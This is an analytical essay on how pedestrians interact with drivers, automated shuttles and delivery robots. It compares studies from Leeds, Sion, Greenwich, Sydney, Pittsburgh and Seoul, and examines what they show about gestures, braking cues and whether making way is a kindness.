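The time each party lost would be a better measure than who gave way. Researchers would compare each pedestrian's actual journey with a straight walk at that person's normal pace. A pedestrian who stands back for five seconds loses that time, and a 13-metre detour to a courtesy crossing adds about ten seconds, even though no conflict occurs. The 20 Ashford conflicts in every 100 in which the driver also gave way would appear as short delays, and most of the 52 as longer ones. Researchers would need to count people who ran separately, because running saves time and hides the pressure they were under. The same calculation for drivers would show whether they shared the delay.

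Delay measurements leave out people who avoid the street, so researchers would also have to count pedestrians entering it and using nearby alternatives, before and after the conversion.

To settle the argument between MVA and its critics, a council would have to change the traffic and the surface at different times. It could divert through traffic from a conventional street for a few months, measure pedestrians' delays, let the traffic back, and only then remove the kerbs and markings. Unchanged streets nearby would show whether the season or the weather had affected behaviour. If pedestrians' delays fall after the kerbs go, with the same number of vehicles at the same speeds and at least as many pedestrians, MVA was right that the design itself matters. If delays fall only while traffic is diverted, Moody and Melia were right that councils should first reduce the number and speed of vehicles.

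## Whether pedestrians rely on movement or on signals

Counting who gives way records how an encounter ended but not what led to it. A pedestrian may stop because a van keeps its speed, or because the driver waves to them to wait. Uttley and colleagues tried to record the steps that led to each outcome, as well as the outcome itself, in the car park of Leeds railway station.

### Sixty-six encounters in a station car park

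People in a car park, as in shared space, mostly have to work out for themselves who goes first, though a car park is not designed as shared space. Vehicles generally stayed below 25 km/h. Two observers worked in eight two-hour sessions between 5 and 8 December 2017. They logged each action in order on a tablet app and then compared notes. They could also check the order against film from a rooftop camera. They recorded 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers, which lasted about eight seconds on average, and 124 between two drivers.

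Pedestrians took priority in 43 of the 66 encounters (65 per cent), drivers in 13 (20 per cent), and neither in the other ten. The table divides the encounters by whether the pedestrian looked towards the driver or the vehicle.

| | Pedestrian looked (43) | Pedestrian did not look (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver kept the same speed | 15 (35%) | 4 (17%) |
| Driver slowed without stopping | 12 (28%) | 15 (65%) |
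| Driver stopped | 16 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| | | |
| Pedestrian went first | 29 (67%) | 14 (61%) |
| Driver went first | 8 (19%) | 5 (22%) |
| Neither took priority | 6 (14%) | 4 (17%) |

Drivers tended to slow without stopping when the pedestrian did not look (*p* = 0.019). Uttley and colleagues think that a look prompts the driver to make a clear decision to stop or carry on. If the pedestrian does not look, they think the driver cannot tell whether the pedestrian has noticed the car, and slows down so that either is still possible.

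The cause could also run the other way, since a car that keeps coming or stops right in front of someone is more likely to attract a look than one that slows gently. The published tables do not show whether the look came before or after the driver reacted, although the app stored the order of events. The observers also did not record exactly where the pedestrian was, and a driver will stop for someone directly ahead whether or not that person looks up.

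Looking made no detectable difference to who went first (*p* = 0.80), but there were so few encounters that the test could detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more.

In the 66 encounters, drivers took priority over 13 of the 48 lone pedestrians and none of the 18 groups. If being in a group made no difference, the chance that all 13 would involve lone pedestrians would be about one in 100. This agrees with the Greenwich finding that groups hold their course more often. Drivers slowed or stopped for 15 of the 18 groups and 32 of the 48 lone pedestrians, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups may therefore have gone first because they kept walking, rather than because drivers were more willing to give way to them.

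Uttley and colleagues ran four tests on the pedestrian data and call the study exploratory. A Bonferroni correction for four tests lowers the significance cut-off to 0.0125. Neither the result for looking nor the result for groups (*p* = 0.027) meets it, so both need repeating elsewhere.

Pedestrians moved their hands in 17 per cent of encounters, and drivers did so in six of the 52 encounters where observers could see them. Most of these movements expressed thanks or showed who had right of way. Drivers used headlights, indicators or the horn in 11 per cent.

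### Fewer gestures on ordinary roads

The same research group studied faster roads at about the same time. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports on 701 encounters between pedestrians and drivers at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, nearly all on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Pedestrians made hand gestures in 38 encounters, or 5 per cent. Drivers did so in 19 of the 475 encounters in which observers recorded the driver's hands, or 4 per cent. Two drivers flashed their lights and none used the horn.

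Merat and colleagues had earlier put the pedestrians' figure below 4 per cent, probably because they divided 38 by all 989 of the project's observations, which gives 3.8 per cent. In 288 of those observations, the pedestrian and the vehicle never met.

Dey and Terken coded video of busy traffic for *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2017). They describe explicit communication as "rare to non-existent" and conclude that eye contact does not play a major role. About 96 per cent of the pedestrians made no gesture to a driver, and no driver gestured to a pedestrian.

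One much higher figure seems to contradict these. Uttley and colleagues cite Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing to Cross*, for explicit communication in 15 per cent of cases. Rasouli and colleagues took 346 short clips from about 240 hours of film shot through the windscreens of two cars, mostly in the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk. Their table of pedestrians' responses to drivers lists 162 in all:

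- 71 stops
- 29 cases of clearing the path
- 24 cases of slowing down
- 14 cases of speeding up
- 13 hand gestures
- 11 nods

The gestures and nods make up 24 of the 162 responses, or 15 per cent. But most of the dataset's 654 samples of pedestrian behaviour include no response to a driver. The gestures and nods occur in at most 3.7 per cent of all the samples, which is close to the figures from Lee's and Dey's teams. The researchers chose the clips, so none of these percentages describes pedestrians in general.

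Rasouli and colleagues nevertheless say that pedestrians communicate in more than 90 per cent of cases, because they count looking at the approaching car as a signal to the driver that the pedestrian means to cross. At Lee's six sites, 89 per cent of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle, but Lee and colleagues do not treat this as explicit communication. The two teams saw much the same behaviour but classified it differently. A pedestrian looks mainly to find out what the car is doing, but the driver can also learn something from the look. At Leeds station, the link between looking and the driver's response suggests that drivers do learn from it, if the look came first.

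Eye contact is harder to study than looking, because an observer has to know where both people are looking at the same moment. Lee and colleagues dropped their category for clear eye contact after their pilot study because nobody could establish it with certainty. Very little direct measurement therefore supports claims that eye contact matters or that it doesn't.

### How braking carries a message

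In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of braking in linked simulators at Leeds. One participant sat in a car body on a moving platform, while the other walked around a room with the same virtual street projected on its floor and walls. The driver saw the pedestrian as a moving figure made of balls and blocks.

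Thirty-two pairs completed 1,279 usable trials on a road with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. In each trial, the pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop when the car was between three and seven seconds away, and decided whether to cross one lane to an island in the middle of the road. Half the trials had a zebra crossing. The researchers told both participants in each pair to imagine that they were late for an important meeting.

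At the shorter gaps, drivers mostly either braked firmly or hardly braked at all. With three seconds in hand, the two commonest rates of slowing were close to 0.05 and 3.6 metres per second squared (m/s²). Yang and colleagues relate the way drivers braked to who went first:

| Braking | Typical slowing | Distance from the pedestrian at hardest braking | Who went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and soft | 0.18 m/s² | 72 m | Pedestrian |
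| Late and hard | 2.88 m/s² | 22 m | Pedestrian |
| Late and soft | 0.02 m/s² | 32 m | Driver |

Late, soft braking is a sign that a pedestrian should wait, because the car may not stop. At 48 km/h, a car 32 metres away must start braking immediately at about 2.8 m/s² to stop in time. If it is hardly slowing, the driver either does not mean to stop or will soon be unable to. Hard braking at 2.88 m/s² takes about 10 km/h off the car's speed in a second, which a pedestrian can see.

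Early, soft braking is much less convincing as a message. Slowing at 0.18 m/s² takes little more than 1 km/h off the speed in two seconds, and at that rate the car would need nearly 500 metres to stop. A car 72 metres away at 48 km/h takes more than five seconds to arrive, while the pedestrian needs about three and a half seconds to reach the island. Many of these people could have crossed safely even if the driver had not been braking.

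Yang and colleagues control for the length of the gap in their statistical model and still find that pedestrians cross more often when the vehicle slows more strongly. They concede, though, that a pedestrian's movement may sometimes have caused the braking.

They also conclude that braking outweighs the zebra crossing, because the zebra's own effect is no longer significant once the model includes the driver's behaviour. But the model lets that effect vary with the gap, so the figure they test is the zebra's effect at a gap of zero seconds, which nobody faced. In their predictions, the zebra still makes people more likely to cross at gaps of three and four seconds.

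A virtual-reality experiment described by Merat and colleagues also casts doubt on how closely pedestrians follow a car's braking. Participants wore headsets and chose when to cross in front of a car approaching at 25 to 35 mph. In trials where the car slowed down for them, 51 per cent of crossings began before it started to slow, 18 per cent while it was braking and 31 per cent after it had stopped. Participants were still using the vehicle's movement, but mostly its distance or whether it had stopped.

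### Do slow places bring out more signals?

Uttley and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, think that explicit signals may be commoner where vehicles are slow and priority is unclear.

Stopping distances give a reason to expect this. A car braking at 2.88 m/s² from 48 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop, so the driver has to show early whether he will. At the 7.6 km/h of the Sydney cart, the same braking stops the vehicle in less than a metre. The driver can brake at the last moment, and until then the pedestrian can learn very little from the vehicle's movement, so a wave might be useful. But a pedestrian next to such a slow vehicle can also walk on, see what happens and step back if necessary.

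The counts do not support a simple link with speed.

| Place | Vehicle speed | Encounters | Pedestrians who gestured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds road junction | 50 km/h limit | 199 | 4% |
| Munich zebra crossing | 50 km/h limit | 71 | 11% |
| Leeds station car park | Mostly below 25 km/h | 66 | 17% |
| Sydney campus | About 7.6 km/h | 304 | About 2% |
| Greenwich pods, passing encounters | Slow | 264 | Under 1% |

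The best evidence for the conjecture is the difference between the two Leeds sites, because the same group studied both within a few weeks. The gap between 4 and 17 per cent is too wide to be due to chance. However, 83 per cent of the pedestrians at the junction looked 18 to 30 years old, while most of those in the car park looked older. The car park observers also logged any hand movement, whereas Lee's team counted only waves and raised hands.

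Vehicles in Sydney and Greenwich were slow, but gestures were far less common. The Sydney study counted only people who reacted, which should have raised its percentage of gestures, if anything. Smiles accompanied 9 per cent of the Sydney reactions, but neither Leeds study reports smiles.

Neither Sydney nor Greenwich is a fair test, because the Sydney driver avoided signalling and the Greenwich pods drove themselves. The encounters also differed from those at Leeds station, where pedestrians usually went first and had a reason to say thank you. People who step aside for a cart coming up behind them have done the driver a favour, so the driver might be expected to wave.

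Pedestrians may therefore gesture in response to a driver's courtesy rather than to low speed. The Munich zebra crossing fits this idea, because drivers slowed for 73 per cent of pedestrians there and gestures were relatively common despite the 50 km/h limit. A traffic island elsewhere in Munich does not fit, because nine of the 87 pedestrians gestured there even though drivers slowed for only 11 per cent.

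### Evidence that signals have an effect

Signals may work even if pedestrians rarely use them. Uttley and colleagues cite an American study of ten crosswalks without traffic lights, where drivers gave way to pedestrians in 12 per cent of encounters on average. When the pedestrian held out an arm or raised a hand towards the driver, this rose to as much as 45 per cent. This is the best evidence that signals matter, because it shows drivers giving way when most would not have done so otherwise.

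Drivers' signals affect pedestrians too. For *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment in which people watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they felt safe to cross. The share who felt safe rose from 31 per cent without eye contact from the driver to 50 per cent with it, though the car's movement still mattered more. Participants also only had to report feeling safe while watching a screen, which is easier than stepping off a kerb.

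The 124 encounters between drivers at Leeds station showed a similar pattern. When one driver used a signal, usually an indicator, the other kept the same speed in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent without one (*p* = 0.054). But drivers mostly signal to each other with their vehicles' lights, so we can learn little from this about waves and nods.

The low counts of gestures on ordinary roads support the view that pedestrians rely on movement, as does the purpose of many gestures. Rasouli and colleagues say that pedestrians mostly nod or gesture in response to something the driver has already done, often to show gratitude. A gesture of thanks cannot have settled who went first. But pedestrians used some gestures to let the driver go, and those may well have settled it. None of the published counts separates these gestures from thanks.

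Lee and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 144 of the pedestrians they had watched, and the answers also seem to favour movement. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver in deciding to cross. But the questionnaire's list of "vehicle-based" information includes flashing lights and indicators, which are explicit signals. The scoring also counts how many items a person ticked, so someone who noticed a car's speed, distance and braking scores 43 per cent on the vehicle list, while someone who relied entirely on eye contact scores 20 per cent on the driver list.

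Pedestrians and drivers may also need different information about each other. A pedestrian can judge a great deal from a car's speed and distance. Rasouli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw only pedestrians' paths could not correctly judge whether the pedestrians were about to cross. Posture and head and leg movements seem to help, and a driver has to read these from a person who may be able to change direction within a single step.

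### Recording the order of events

Uttley and colleagues could learn more from their existing data by picking out the looks and gestures that came before either party gave way. But about eleven pedestrian gestures are too few for a firm answer. At the rate seen in the car park, it would take about 600 encounters to record 100 in which the pedestrian gestured, or roughly 50 hours for two observers working as fast as those in Leeds.

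Researchers would also need to know exactly when the driver began to brake, which a log of the vehicle's speed would show. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) developed a method for detecting eye contact and tested it indoors on 30 people acting as pedestrians in scripted encounters. The method uses wearable equipment, so researchers would not have to guess from a distance where the driver and pedestrian were looking, but people wearing the equipment know they are being studied.

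An experiment with an instructed driver could separate the effect of a wave from the effect of braking. The driver would brake the same way every time and wave to the pedestrian in a randomly chosen half of the encounters. The experiment should be run on a 50 km/h road and again at walking pace, with crossing and passing encounters kept separate. If the wave gets people moving sooner only at walking pace, Lee and colleagues were right that signals matter more in slow places. If it makes no difference at either speed, pedestrians don't need it.

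## Whether making way for a vehicle is a kindness

People thank each other for favours, so the thanks that observers noted at Leeds station suggest that somebody there had done one. It is less clear that a pedestrian who makes way for a vehicle has done the driver a favour. Suppose the two friends walking up the middle of the street hear the van behind them and step to the left. They may do it out of courtesy, because the driver has parcels to deliver and moving is no trouble. They may do it out of caution, because they don't want to be run over. Or they may be sure that the driver won't hit them and move out of discomfort, because it is unpleasant to stroll with a van close behind them. Their movement would look the same on film in all three cases.

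The friends' reason for making way affects what they will do next time. If they do it out of courtesy, they will probably continue as long as they think the driver deserves it. If they do it out of caution, they will probably become less cautious if they learn that the vehicle always stops, as Millard-Ball predicts for automated vehicles. If they do it because the vehicle makes them uncomfortable, they may end up taking another street.

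### Definitions with and without a motive

Researchers who study helpfulness in traffic often start from a questionnaire for drivers. Harris, Houston and colleagues (2014), in *The Prosocial and Aggressive Driving Inventory (PADI)*, define prosocial driving as a pattern of safe driving that may protect passengers, other drivers and pedestrians, and that "promotes effective cooperation with others". They deliberately leave out the driver's feelings and motives, so a driver who slows down near a school only to avoid a fine is driving prosocially.

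They present this as consistent with two older definitions, which differ on whether intention matters. The psychologist Daniel Batson describes prosocial behaviour as actions "intended to benefit" other people. In 1981, Jane Piliavin and colleagues described it as actions that society defines as generally beneficial, whatever the person intended. Harris and colleagues follow Piliavin in practice, since nothing in their questionnaire is about intention.

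The questionnaire has 17 statements about prosocial driving, and drivers answer on a six-point scale from "never" to "always". The researchers tested it on 1,217 students in Florida and Minnesota. They took many of the statements from US state driving manuals, so most describe what a careful, law-abiding driver does anyway, such as using indicators, stopping fully at stop signs and taking extra care around pedestrians. One is about yielding when another driver has the right of way. None is about giving up one's own right of way or about what pedestrians do.

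More agreeable students reported more prosocial driving. Among equally agreeable students, those who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, also reported slightly more of it (a correlation of 0.10). Harris and colleagues found the reason unclear. A simple explanation is that worry makes people drive carefully, and the questionnaire does not distinguish this caution from courtesy. The correlation is very weak, though, and relies on students' descriptions of their own driving.

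The disagreement over motive extends across psychology. In *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann review the definitions and find that nearly all require an action to promote the welfare of someone other than the person acting. The definitions differ over whether motives matter, whether the action must involve a sacrifice, and what part society's view plays. The two friends probably wouldn't meet a definition that requires a sacrifice, because they only took two steps to the left. In a New Zealand shared zone, they may also have only been obeying the law.

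A definition can also leave out cases that most people would call kind. In a conference abstract about automated vehicles in San Francisco, Hauber, Preis and Engeln describe prosocial traffic behaviour as yielding, coordinating and signalling "to reduce others' risk". Pedestrians who step aside for a van mostly reduce their own risk. The elderly woman in Sydney who cleared a blocked entrance for the waiting cart would not strictly fit the definition either, because the driver was delayed but in no danger.

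### The Sydney reactions under different definitions

Wang and colleagues, citing Harris and colleagues among others, define prosocial behaviour in traffic as actions that benefit other road users. They apply the term chiefly to the two episodes in which someone directed other people out of the cart's way. But anyone who moved aside for the cart also benefited its driver, so the definition covers far more of the 304 reactions than those two.

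| What counts as prosocial | Interactions | Share of the 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Directing other people so that the vehicle can pass | 2 | 0.7% |
| The above, plus warning a companion, gesturing to the vehicle to go first, or moving onto the lawn | 25 to 31 | 8% to 10% |
| Every main reaction that was a movement adjustment | 170 | 56% |
| All of the above | 170 to 199 | 56% to 65% |

The ranges come from overlap between the codes. The 170 movement adjustments involve no double counting, because each interaction had only one main reaction. But warnings usually accompanied something else. The second row comes to 31 if none of the 25 warnings happened in the same interaction as a gesture, a move onto the lawn or an act of directing others, and to 25 if all of those other acts happened in an interaction that also had a warning.

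The last row has the same problem. Wang and colleagues say that when one friend warned another, the two usually moved aside, so they are already among the 170. The total reaches 199 only if the friends in every warning just looked at the cart, and if the gestures and directing also fell outside the 170. The true figure is probably close to 56 per cent.

The choice of definition affects the prosocial rate much more than chance does. The 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.2 to 2.4 per cent for the two directing episodes and from about 50 to 61 per cent for the 170 adjustments. These intervals assume that the interactions were independent, which is not entirely true, but no plausible correction would bring them near each other. Using the broader definition, a shuttle company could truthfully say that more than half of the pedestrians'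 reactions were prosocial, while a critic using the narrower one could put the figure below one in a hundred.

Neither figure is a good measure of kindness. The higher one includes people who had no time to decide to make way. In 37 of the 40 critical situations, someone had failed to notice the cart, and most of these people then moved out of the way abruptly. Excluding all 37 from the 170 leaves at least 133 adjustments, or 44 per cent, that could have been deliberate. The lower figure leaves out people who gestured to the driver to go first, which is about as clear a courtesy as a pedestrian can offer without speaking.

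A pedestrian who touches a friend's arm to warn them of a vehicle mainly wants to protect the friend, though the driver also benefits. Since the friend is also a road user, the warning is prosocial on almost any definition, but it isn't evidence of how people treat vehicles.

### Stopping aside in Sion

Sociologists who study video of everyday conduct set aside motive and ask how other people can tell that a pedestrian is giving way. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) asked this about an automated shuttle on trial in the old centre of Sion, a Swiss town. The shuttle ran on a fixed route at up to 20 km/h, stopped when it met an unexpected obstacle, and always had a safety operator on board. Nothing on the outside showed that it drove itself, so some pedestrians may not have known.

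Mlynář watched eight hours of video from 2016 and 2017, which cameras inside the shuttle had recorded. He left out the 2018 recordings because the route had changed. He found 35 cases of what he and his colleagues call "stopping aside", and kept 18 in which either the operator acknowledged the pedestrian or the pedestrian visibly broke off walking beforehand or resumed it afterwards. The article goes through five of them second by second. These are mostly passing encounters, with the pedestrian and the shuttle meeting head-on in a narrow street:

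1. The pedestrian slows down, or heads for the side of the street.
2. At the first suitable spot, the pedestrian stops and turns sideways, usually with their back to a wall.
3. The pedestrian looks towards the shuttle as it comes, sometimes taking a last small step backwards.
4. As the shuttle passes, the operator may nod, smile or raise a hand.
5. The pedestrian walks on.

Any of these movements could mean something else; someone who stops may be looking for a key. But together, and in this order, they are so recognisable that other pedestrians act on them. In one case, a stranger in effect warned a woman without meaning to. She was walking out of a narrow street, apparently unaware of the shuttle behind her, when she saw the stranger ahead stop and turn at the corner. She looked at them, and 0.6 seconds later she glanced over her shoulder and could see the shuttle.

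That street is 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle 2.11 metres, leaving about 15 centimetres on each side. Nobody can stand in it while the shuttle goes through, so anyone who has not yet entered must wait outside. The pedestrian at the corner waited until the shuttle had come out. The operator had been talking to passengers while the shuttle drove itself, but she turned to face forward, put her hands on the manual control and nodded to the pedestrian as the shuttle passed.

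Where a street is just wide enough for the shuttle and one person, people walking together have to rearrange themselves. One couple were walking side by side when the shuttle came round a corner. The man saw it first, slowed and turned towards the woman. She moved to the wall while he dropped in behind her for about a second, then both stood with their backs to the wall and shuffled back a little further. The operator held up an open palm to them for about a second. In another case, a man led a boy by the hand behind a parked shuttle, and the boy pointed at the moving one as it went by.

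A group of six, probably a family with four children, had lined up along the wall about seven and a half seconds after coming into view, well before the shuttle reached them. Mlynář and colleagues found that groups began making way earlier than people on their own, presumably because they had more to organise.

The video gives some support for each motive. The operators' thanks suggest courtesy. Standing sideways against a wall and watching the vehicle is what a cautious person would do, and it also makes the person narrower. One boy in the family pressed himself flat against the wall with his arms spread and his head tipped back. This could show fear, but he was more likely making fun of the procedure, since he struck the pose twice and the passengers laughed. Some people may have stood still to get a good view of an unusual vehicle.

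The thanks are weaker evidence of courtesy than they seem. Mlynář and colleagues describe gratitude as present throughout the cases they analysed, but acknowledgement by the operator was one way a case could qualify for the group of 18, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often operators thanked people. The researchers also point out that operators thanked pedestrians only for doing what everyone expects in a narrow street. People also thank cashiers for handing over change, though neither side considers it a favour.

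Waiting in the 2.40-metre-wide street is hardly evidence of kindness, because the shuttle would have blocked any pedestrian who kept walking. The wider streets are more informative. In one of them, a man stopped with his back to the wall, and about a second later the shuttle stopped too. The operator nodded and the man walked past. The nod may have meant "thank you" or "go ahead". The shuttle stops automatically for unexpected obstacles, but Mlynář and colleagues observe that pedestrians routinely treat such a stop as the shuttle giving way to them, which would mean they mistake a safety function for a courtesy.

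People who disliked the shuttle enough to avoid it would be missing from this video. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on the same trial in which local residents said they stayed away from the shuttle, or walked "extremely carefully" around it. At least some of the people along the walls in Sion were probably there out of caution or discomfort. The same may be true of the people at Greenwich who preferred the open side of the lane when a pod passed, since their choice of side didn't help the pod.

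### How it looks from the driver's seat

Researchers can also ask how the driver sees the act. In *SPAT*, Şahin Ippoliti, Colley and colleagues showed 318 people in the United States four illustrated traffic scenes online and asked them to rate the other road user on pairs of adjectives such as "helpful" and "unhelpful". The final set had 12 pairs, scored out of 7, with higher scores meaning more prosocial. In one scene the participant was driving and a pedestrian gave up the right of way. This pedestrian scored 6.03. A driver who gave up the right of way to a pedestrian scored 6.07, and a pedestrian trying to annoy the driver scored 2.52.

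So people see a pedestrian who gives way as just as considerate as a driver who does. However, the survey made that answer likely, because the researchers chose the scene as an example of prosocial behaviour, showed participants Harris and colleagues' definition before they began, and included "prosocial" and "antisocial" among the adjectives.

Participants rated the pedestrian who gave way 6.63 for socialness, which covers being helpful and courteous, but only 3.56 for predictability, below the middle of the scale. They thought the gesture generous, perhaps partly because they did not expect it. In Sion, where making way was normal, the operators thanked people with a nod.

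Participants also considered motives, although Harris and colleagues' definition does not. Some thought that a pedestrian who insisted on the right of way would not be aggressive, because the rules allow it. Yet they judged the annoying pedestrian harshly for the intention they perceived, even when that pedestrian kept to the rules. Road users evidently care why somebody acts, so a researcher who counts only benefits is not measuring what they mean by kindness.

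### Who gets the favour when nobody is on board

On the Sion shuttle, the operator thanked people on behalf of a vehicle she was often not driving. Mlynář and colleagues ask who would thank people if she were not there, and whom pedestrians would thank when the vehicle gives way to them. To thank people for stopping, a vehicle must also detect whether they stopped for it or to read a message. One person who stopped to the side in Sion was looking down at a phone.

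Making way for a vehicle with no operator can still benefit someone. Passengers on a shuttle reach their stop a few seconds sooner, as does a delivery to a waiting customer. When an empty shuttle is returning to its depot, the benefit goes to its owner and perhaps to people stuck behind it. If prosocial behaviour must improve somebody's welfare, the same step aside can qualify in all these cases, but whom it helps depends on the vehicle's trip.

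Pedestrians cannot always see whether a person or a machine is driving, and they may not care. People readily see good manners in a machine. In a second study, Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues had 24 drivers meet an apparently driverless car where parked cars left room for only one to pass at a time. Its driver was hidden under a costume made to look like a car seat. When a light display on the front showed that the car was slowing, participants rated it 5.53 out of 7 for socialness and went first in 64 of 72 encounters. When the display was off, they rated it 4.84 and went first in 32. The hidden driver slowed to match the display, so the higher rating may reflect the car's yielding more than its display. Participants still described the car as helpful and courteous, though they believed it had no driver.

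An experiment could separate courtesy from caution by running the same shuttle up the same street, sometimes full of passengers and sometimes visibly empty, at 5 km/h on some days and 15 km/h on others. People who make way out of courtesy should do so more often, or sooner, for the full shuttle. People who are protecting themselves should respond to its speed, whether or not it has passengers. Discomfort is harder to isolate, but people who make way because the shuttle makes them uncomfortable should keep well away even when it is slow, and some should avoid the street on days when it runs.

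### Helping delivery robots, and getting in their way

Delivery robots offer a partial test of whether making way for a vehicle is a kindness, because they carry nobody and are too small to frighten most adults. In 2021 Pittsburgh tried out robots from the company Kiwibot that weighed about 15 kilograms and travelled at up to 6.4 km/h. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues watched the robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and saw passers-by treat them very differently. One woman found a robot with its front wheel stuck beside the pavement. She looked it over for about a minute, spoke to it softly, lifted it free, patted it and walked off smiling. A man who found another stuck robot posed his dog in front of it for a photograph and did not help.

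Others got in the robots' way, mostly out of curiosity. A mother and four children gathered round a robot that had stopped for them and stayed for more than a minute. Two boys tried to push a stationary robot, then stood in front of a second one with their hands against it and asked whether it could see them. Nobody seems to have meant any harm, but the robots could not move until the people left.

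Some people did mean harm. Over the six months, residents and the company's staff reported 17 incidents, 13 of them deliberate. Seven people kicked a robot, three turned one over or threw it into a dumpster, and there were three cases of vandalism. One robot collided with a vehicle and another with a seated café customer. The remaining two incidents are not itemised. The robots made about 1,400 simulated deliveries and nine real ones, so there was roughly one deliberate attack per hundred trips.

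The evidence does not show that people attack robots more often than they help them. The incident list covers the whole pilot, but Weinberg and colleagues could record help only when they were watching, and they do not give a total. People also have a reason to report a robot in a dumpster, while almost nobody reports having lifted one over a crack.

The same bias can work in the other direction. Heavy snow often trapped delivery robots in Tallinn, and stories of people helping them became popular. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes police officers who stopped traffic for a robot and published the video. It also quotes a diplomat who freed a robot after it asked him aloud for help. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied such rescues through observation, their own experience and online comments.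 Weinberg and colleagues, who report four days of fieldwork, say that passers-by were generally friendly and often called the robots cute online. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites cuteness as one reason the Estonian researchers gave for the help. This reason may not apply to a two-tonne shuttle.

These rescues are the clearest examples of people helping a vehicle with nobody on board. The helpers were in no danger and could have walked past, so caution cannot explain what they did. Being kind to a robot can also mean doing unpaid work for its owner. Some commenters in Estonia objected that people were working for the delivery companies for nothing, and that the stuck robots were blocking the pavement.

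It is much less clear that making way for a moving robot is a kindness. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed robots for a week in each of two districts of Seoul, where the robots had been running for more than a year. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for them. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request, which gave the paper its title. Cheon and Shin put "courtesy" in quotation marks when they describe people giving way, because it goes only one way.

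The Seoul fieldwork gives good reasons to doubt that making way for a robot is a kindness. In the busier district, commuters hurrying along and looking ahead often noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment, and dodged them as they would a bollard. In the quieter district, people had time to stop and watch, but some also opened the lids of parked robots while waiting for their own food. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which appears to draw on the same fieldwork, reports that some people showed sympathy for struggling robots while others blocked them for fun.

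These robots pose little danger, so fear of injury cannot be the main reason people in Seoul moved aside. Courtesy is not the only other explanation, because walking into a robot would hurt a shin and spill someone's food, and stepping around it is the easiest way to keep walking. Convenience probably also explains many of the 170 adjustments in Sydney, where a slow cart was about to take up the space in front of people.

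## Whether a missing driver makes pedestrians bolder or more cautious

Automated passenger shuttles are a better guide than delivery robots to how people treat a driverless vehicle that could injure them, because a delivery robot is too small to frighten most adults. Since 2014, towns in several European countries have run such shuttles among pedestrians, slowly and nearly always with a safety operator on board. Researchers have used these trials to study whether people act more boldly around the shuttles, as Millard-Ball predicts they will once they learn that the vehicle always stops, or keep their distance because they cannot tell what it will do.

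### Greenwich, winter 2018

The Greenwich trial is the most useful of these for studying pedestrians, because Hulse analysed crossing and passing encounters separately and recorded how people used the lane without any pods. Each of the four electric pods was 3.7 metres long and carried up to three passengers and a safety operator at about 15 km/h. The pods were labelled "driverless", and reflective windows hid the faces of the people inside. Before the trial, only pedestrians and cyclists used the lane.

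Before the trial, 267 adults who lived or worked in the borough rated the risk of becoming a road casualty on a seven-point scale. They rated pedestrians in ordinary traffic as facing more risk than car passengers but less than cyclists. When they imagined that all vehicles drove themselves, they rated the risk to pedestrians about the same (*p* = 0.54) and the risk to passengers higher. Hulse takes this as evidence against the first step in Millard-Ball's argument, that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around automated vehicles. But Hulse also cites an earlier British survey in which people thought pedestrians would be safer around them, so the belief seems to depend on who is asked.

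Hulse and colleagues report that 43 per cent of 916 people felt positive about automated vehicles before the trial, compared with 84 per cent of the 65 who answered during it. However, 57 of those 65 had ridden in a pod, and people who take a ride probably already liked the idea. Only seven answered as pedestrians, too few to show whether meeting a pod in the street changes people's opinions.

Observers at a T-junction recorded 66 people who reached the crossing point while a pod was approaching at a steady speed. The counts in the last column are calculated from Hulse's percentages.

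| What the person did | People | Share | Set off with the pod 10 m away or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the pod | 32 | 48% | About 17 |
| Crossed behind it | 27 | 41% | About 26 |
| Waited, then crossed | 7 | 11% | – |

At Greenwich, 89 per cent of pedestrians did not wait for the driverless pod, whereas Hulse gives 60 to 65 per cent for studies of ordinary vehicles. The higher figure is weak evidence of boldness, because 27 of the 59 who did not wait walked round the back of the pod after it had gone by. Pedestrians went first in 32 of the 66 encounters, or 48 per cent. They also went first in 48 per cent of conflicts in Elwick Square in Ashford, where the vehicles had drivers.

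Hulse counted a gap as unsafe if the pod was 10 metres away or less, a distance it covered in 2.4 seconds. The lane was 3.3 metres wide, which takes younger adults 2.1 to 2.5 seconds to cross and older adults nearly three. Of the people who did not wait, 74 per cent set off with the pod that close. Most of them then crossed behind it, so a nearby pod was an advantage because it was out of the way sooner. The risk was in crossing in front of a pod that close, which about 17 people did, a quarter of the 66. The observers noted only whether the pod was within 10 metres, so someone who set off briskly at nine metres and was just about safe counts the same as someone who stepped out at three.

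Few people seemed unaware of the pod. The observers saw inattention in 17 per cent of cases and hesitation in 15 per cent. An earlier study of ordinary traffic, which Hulse cites, found about 40 per cent for each. Of those who crossed in front of the pod, 19 per cent sped up while crossing. Nobody tried to signal to it. Hulse concludes that people set off confidently, knowing the pod was there, and became more careful as it got closer.

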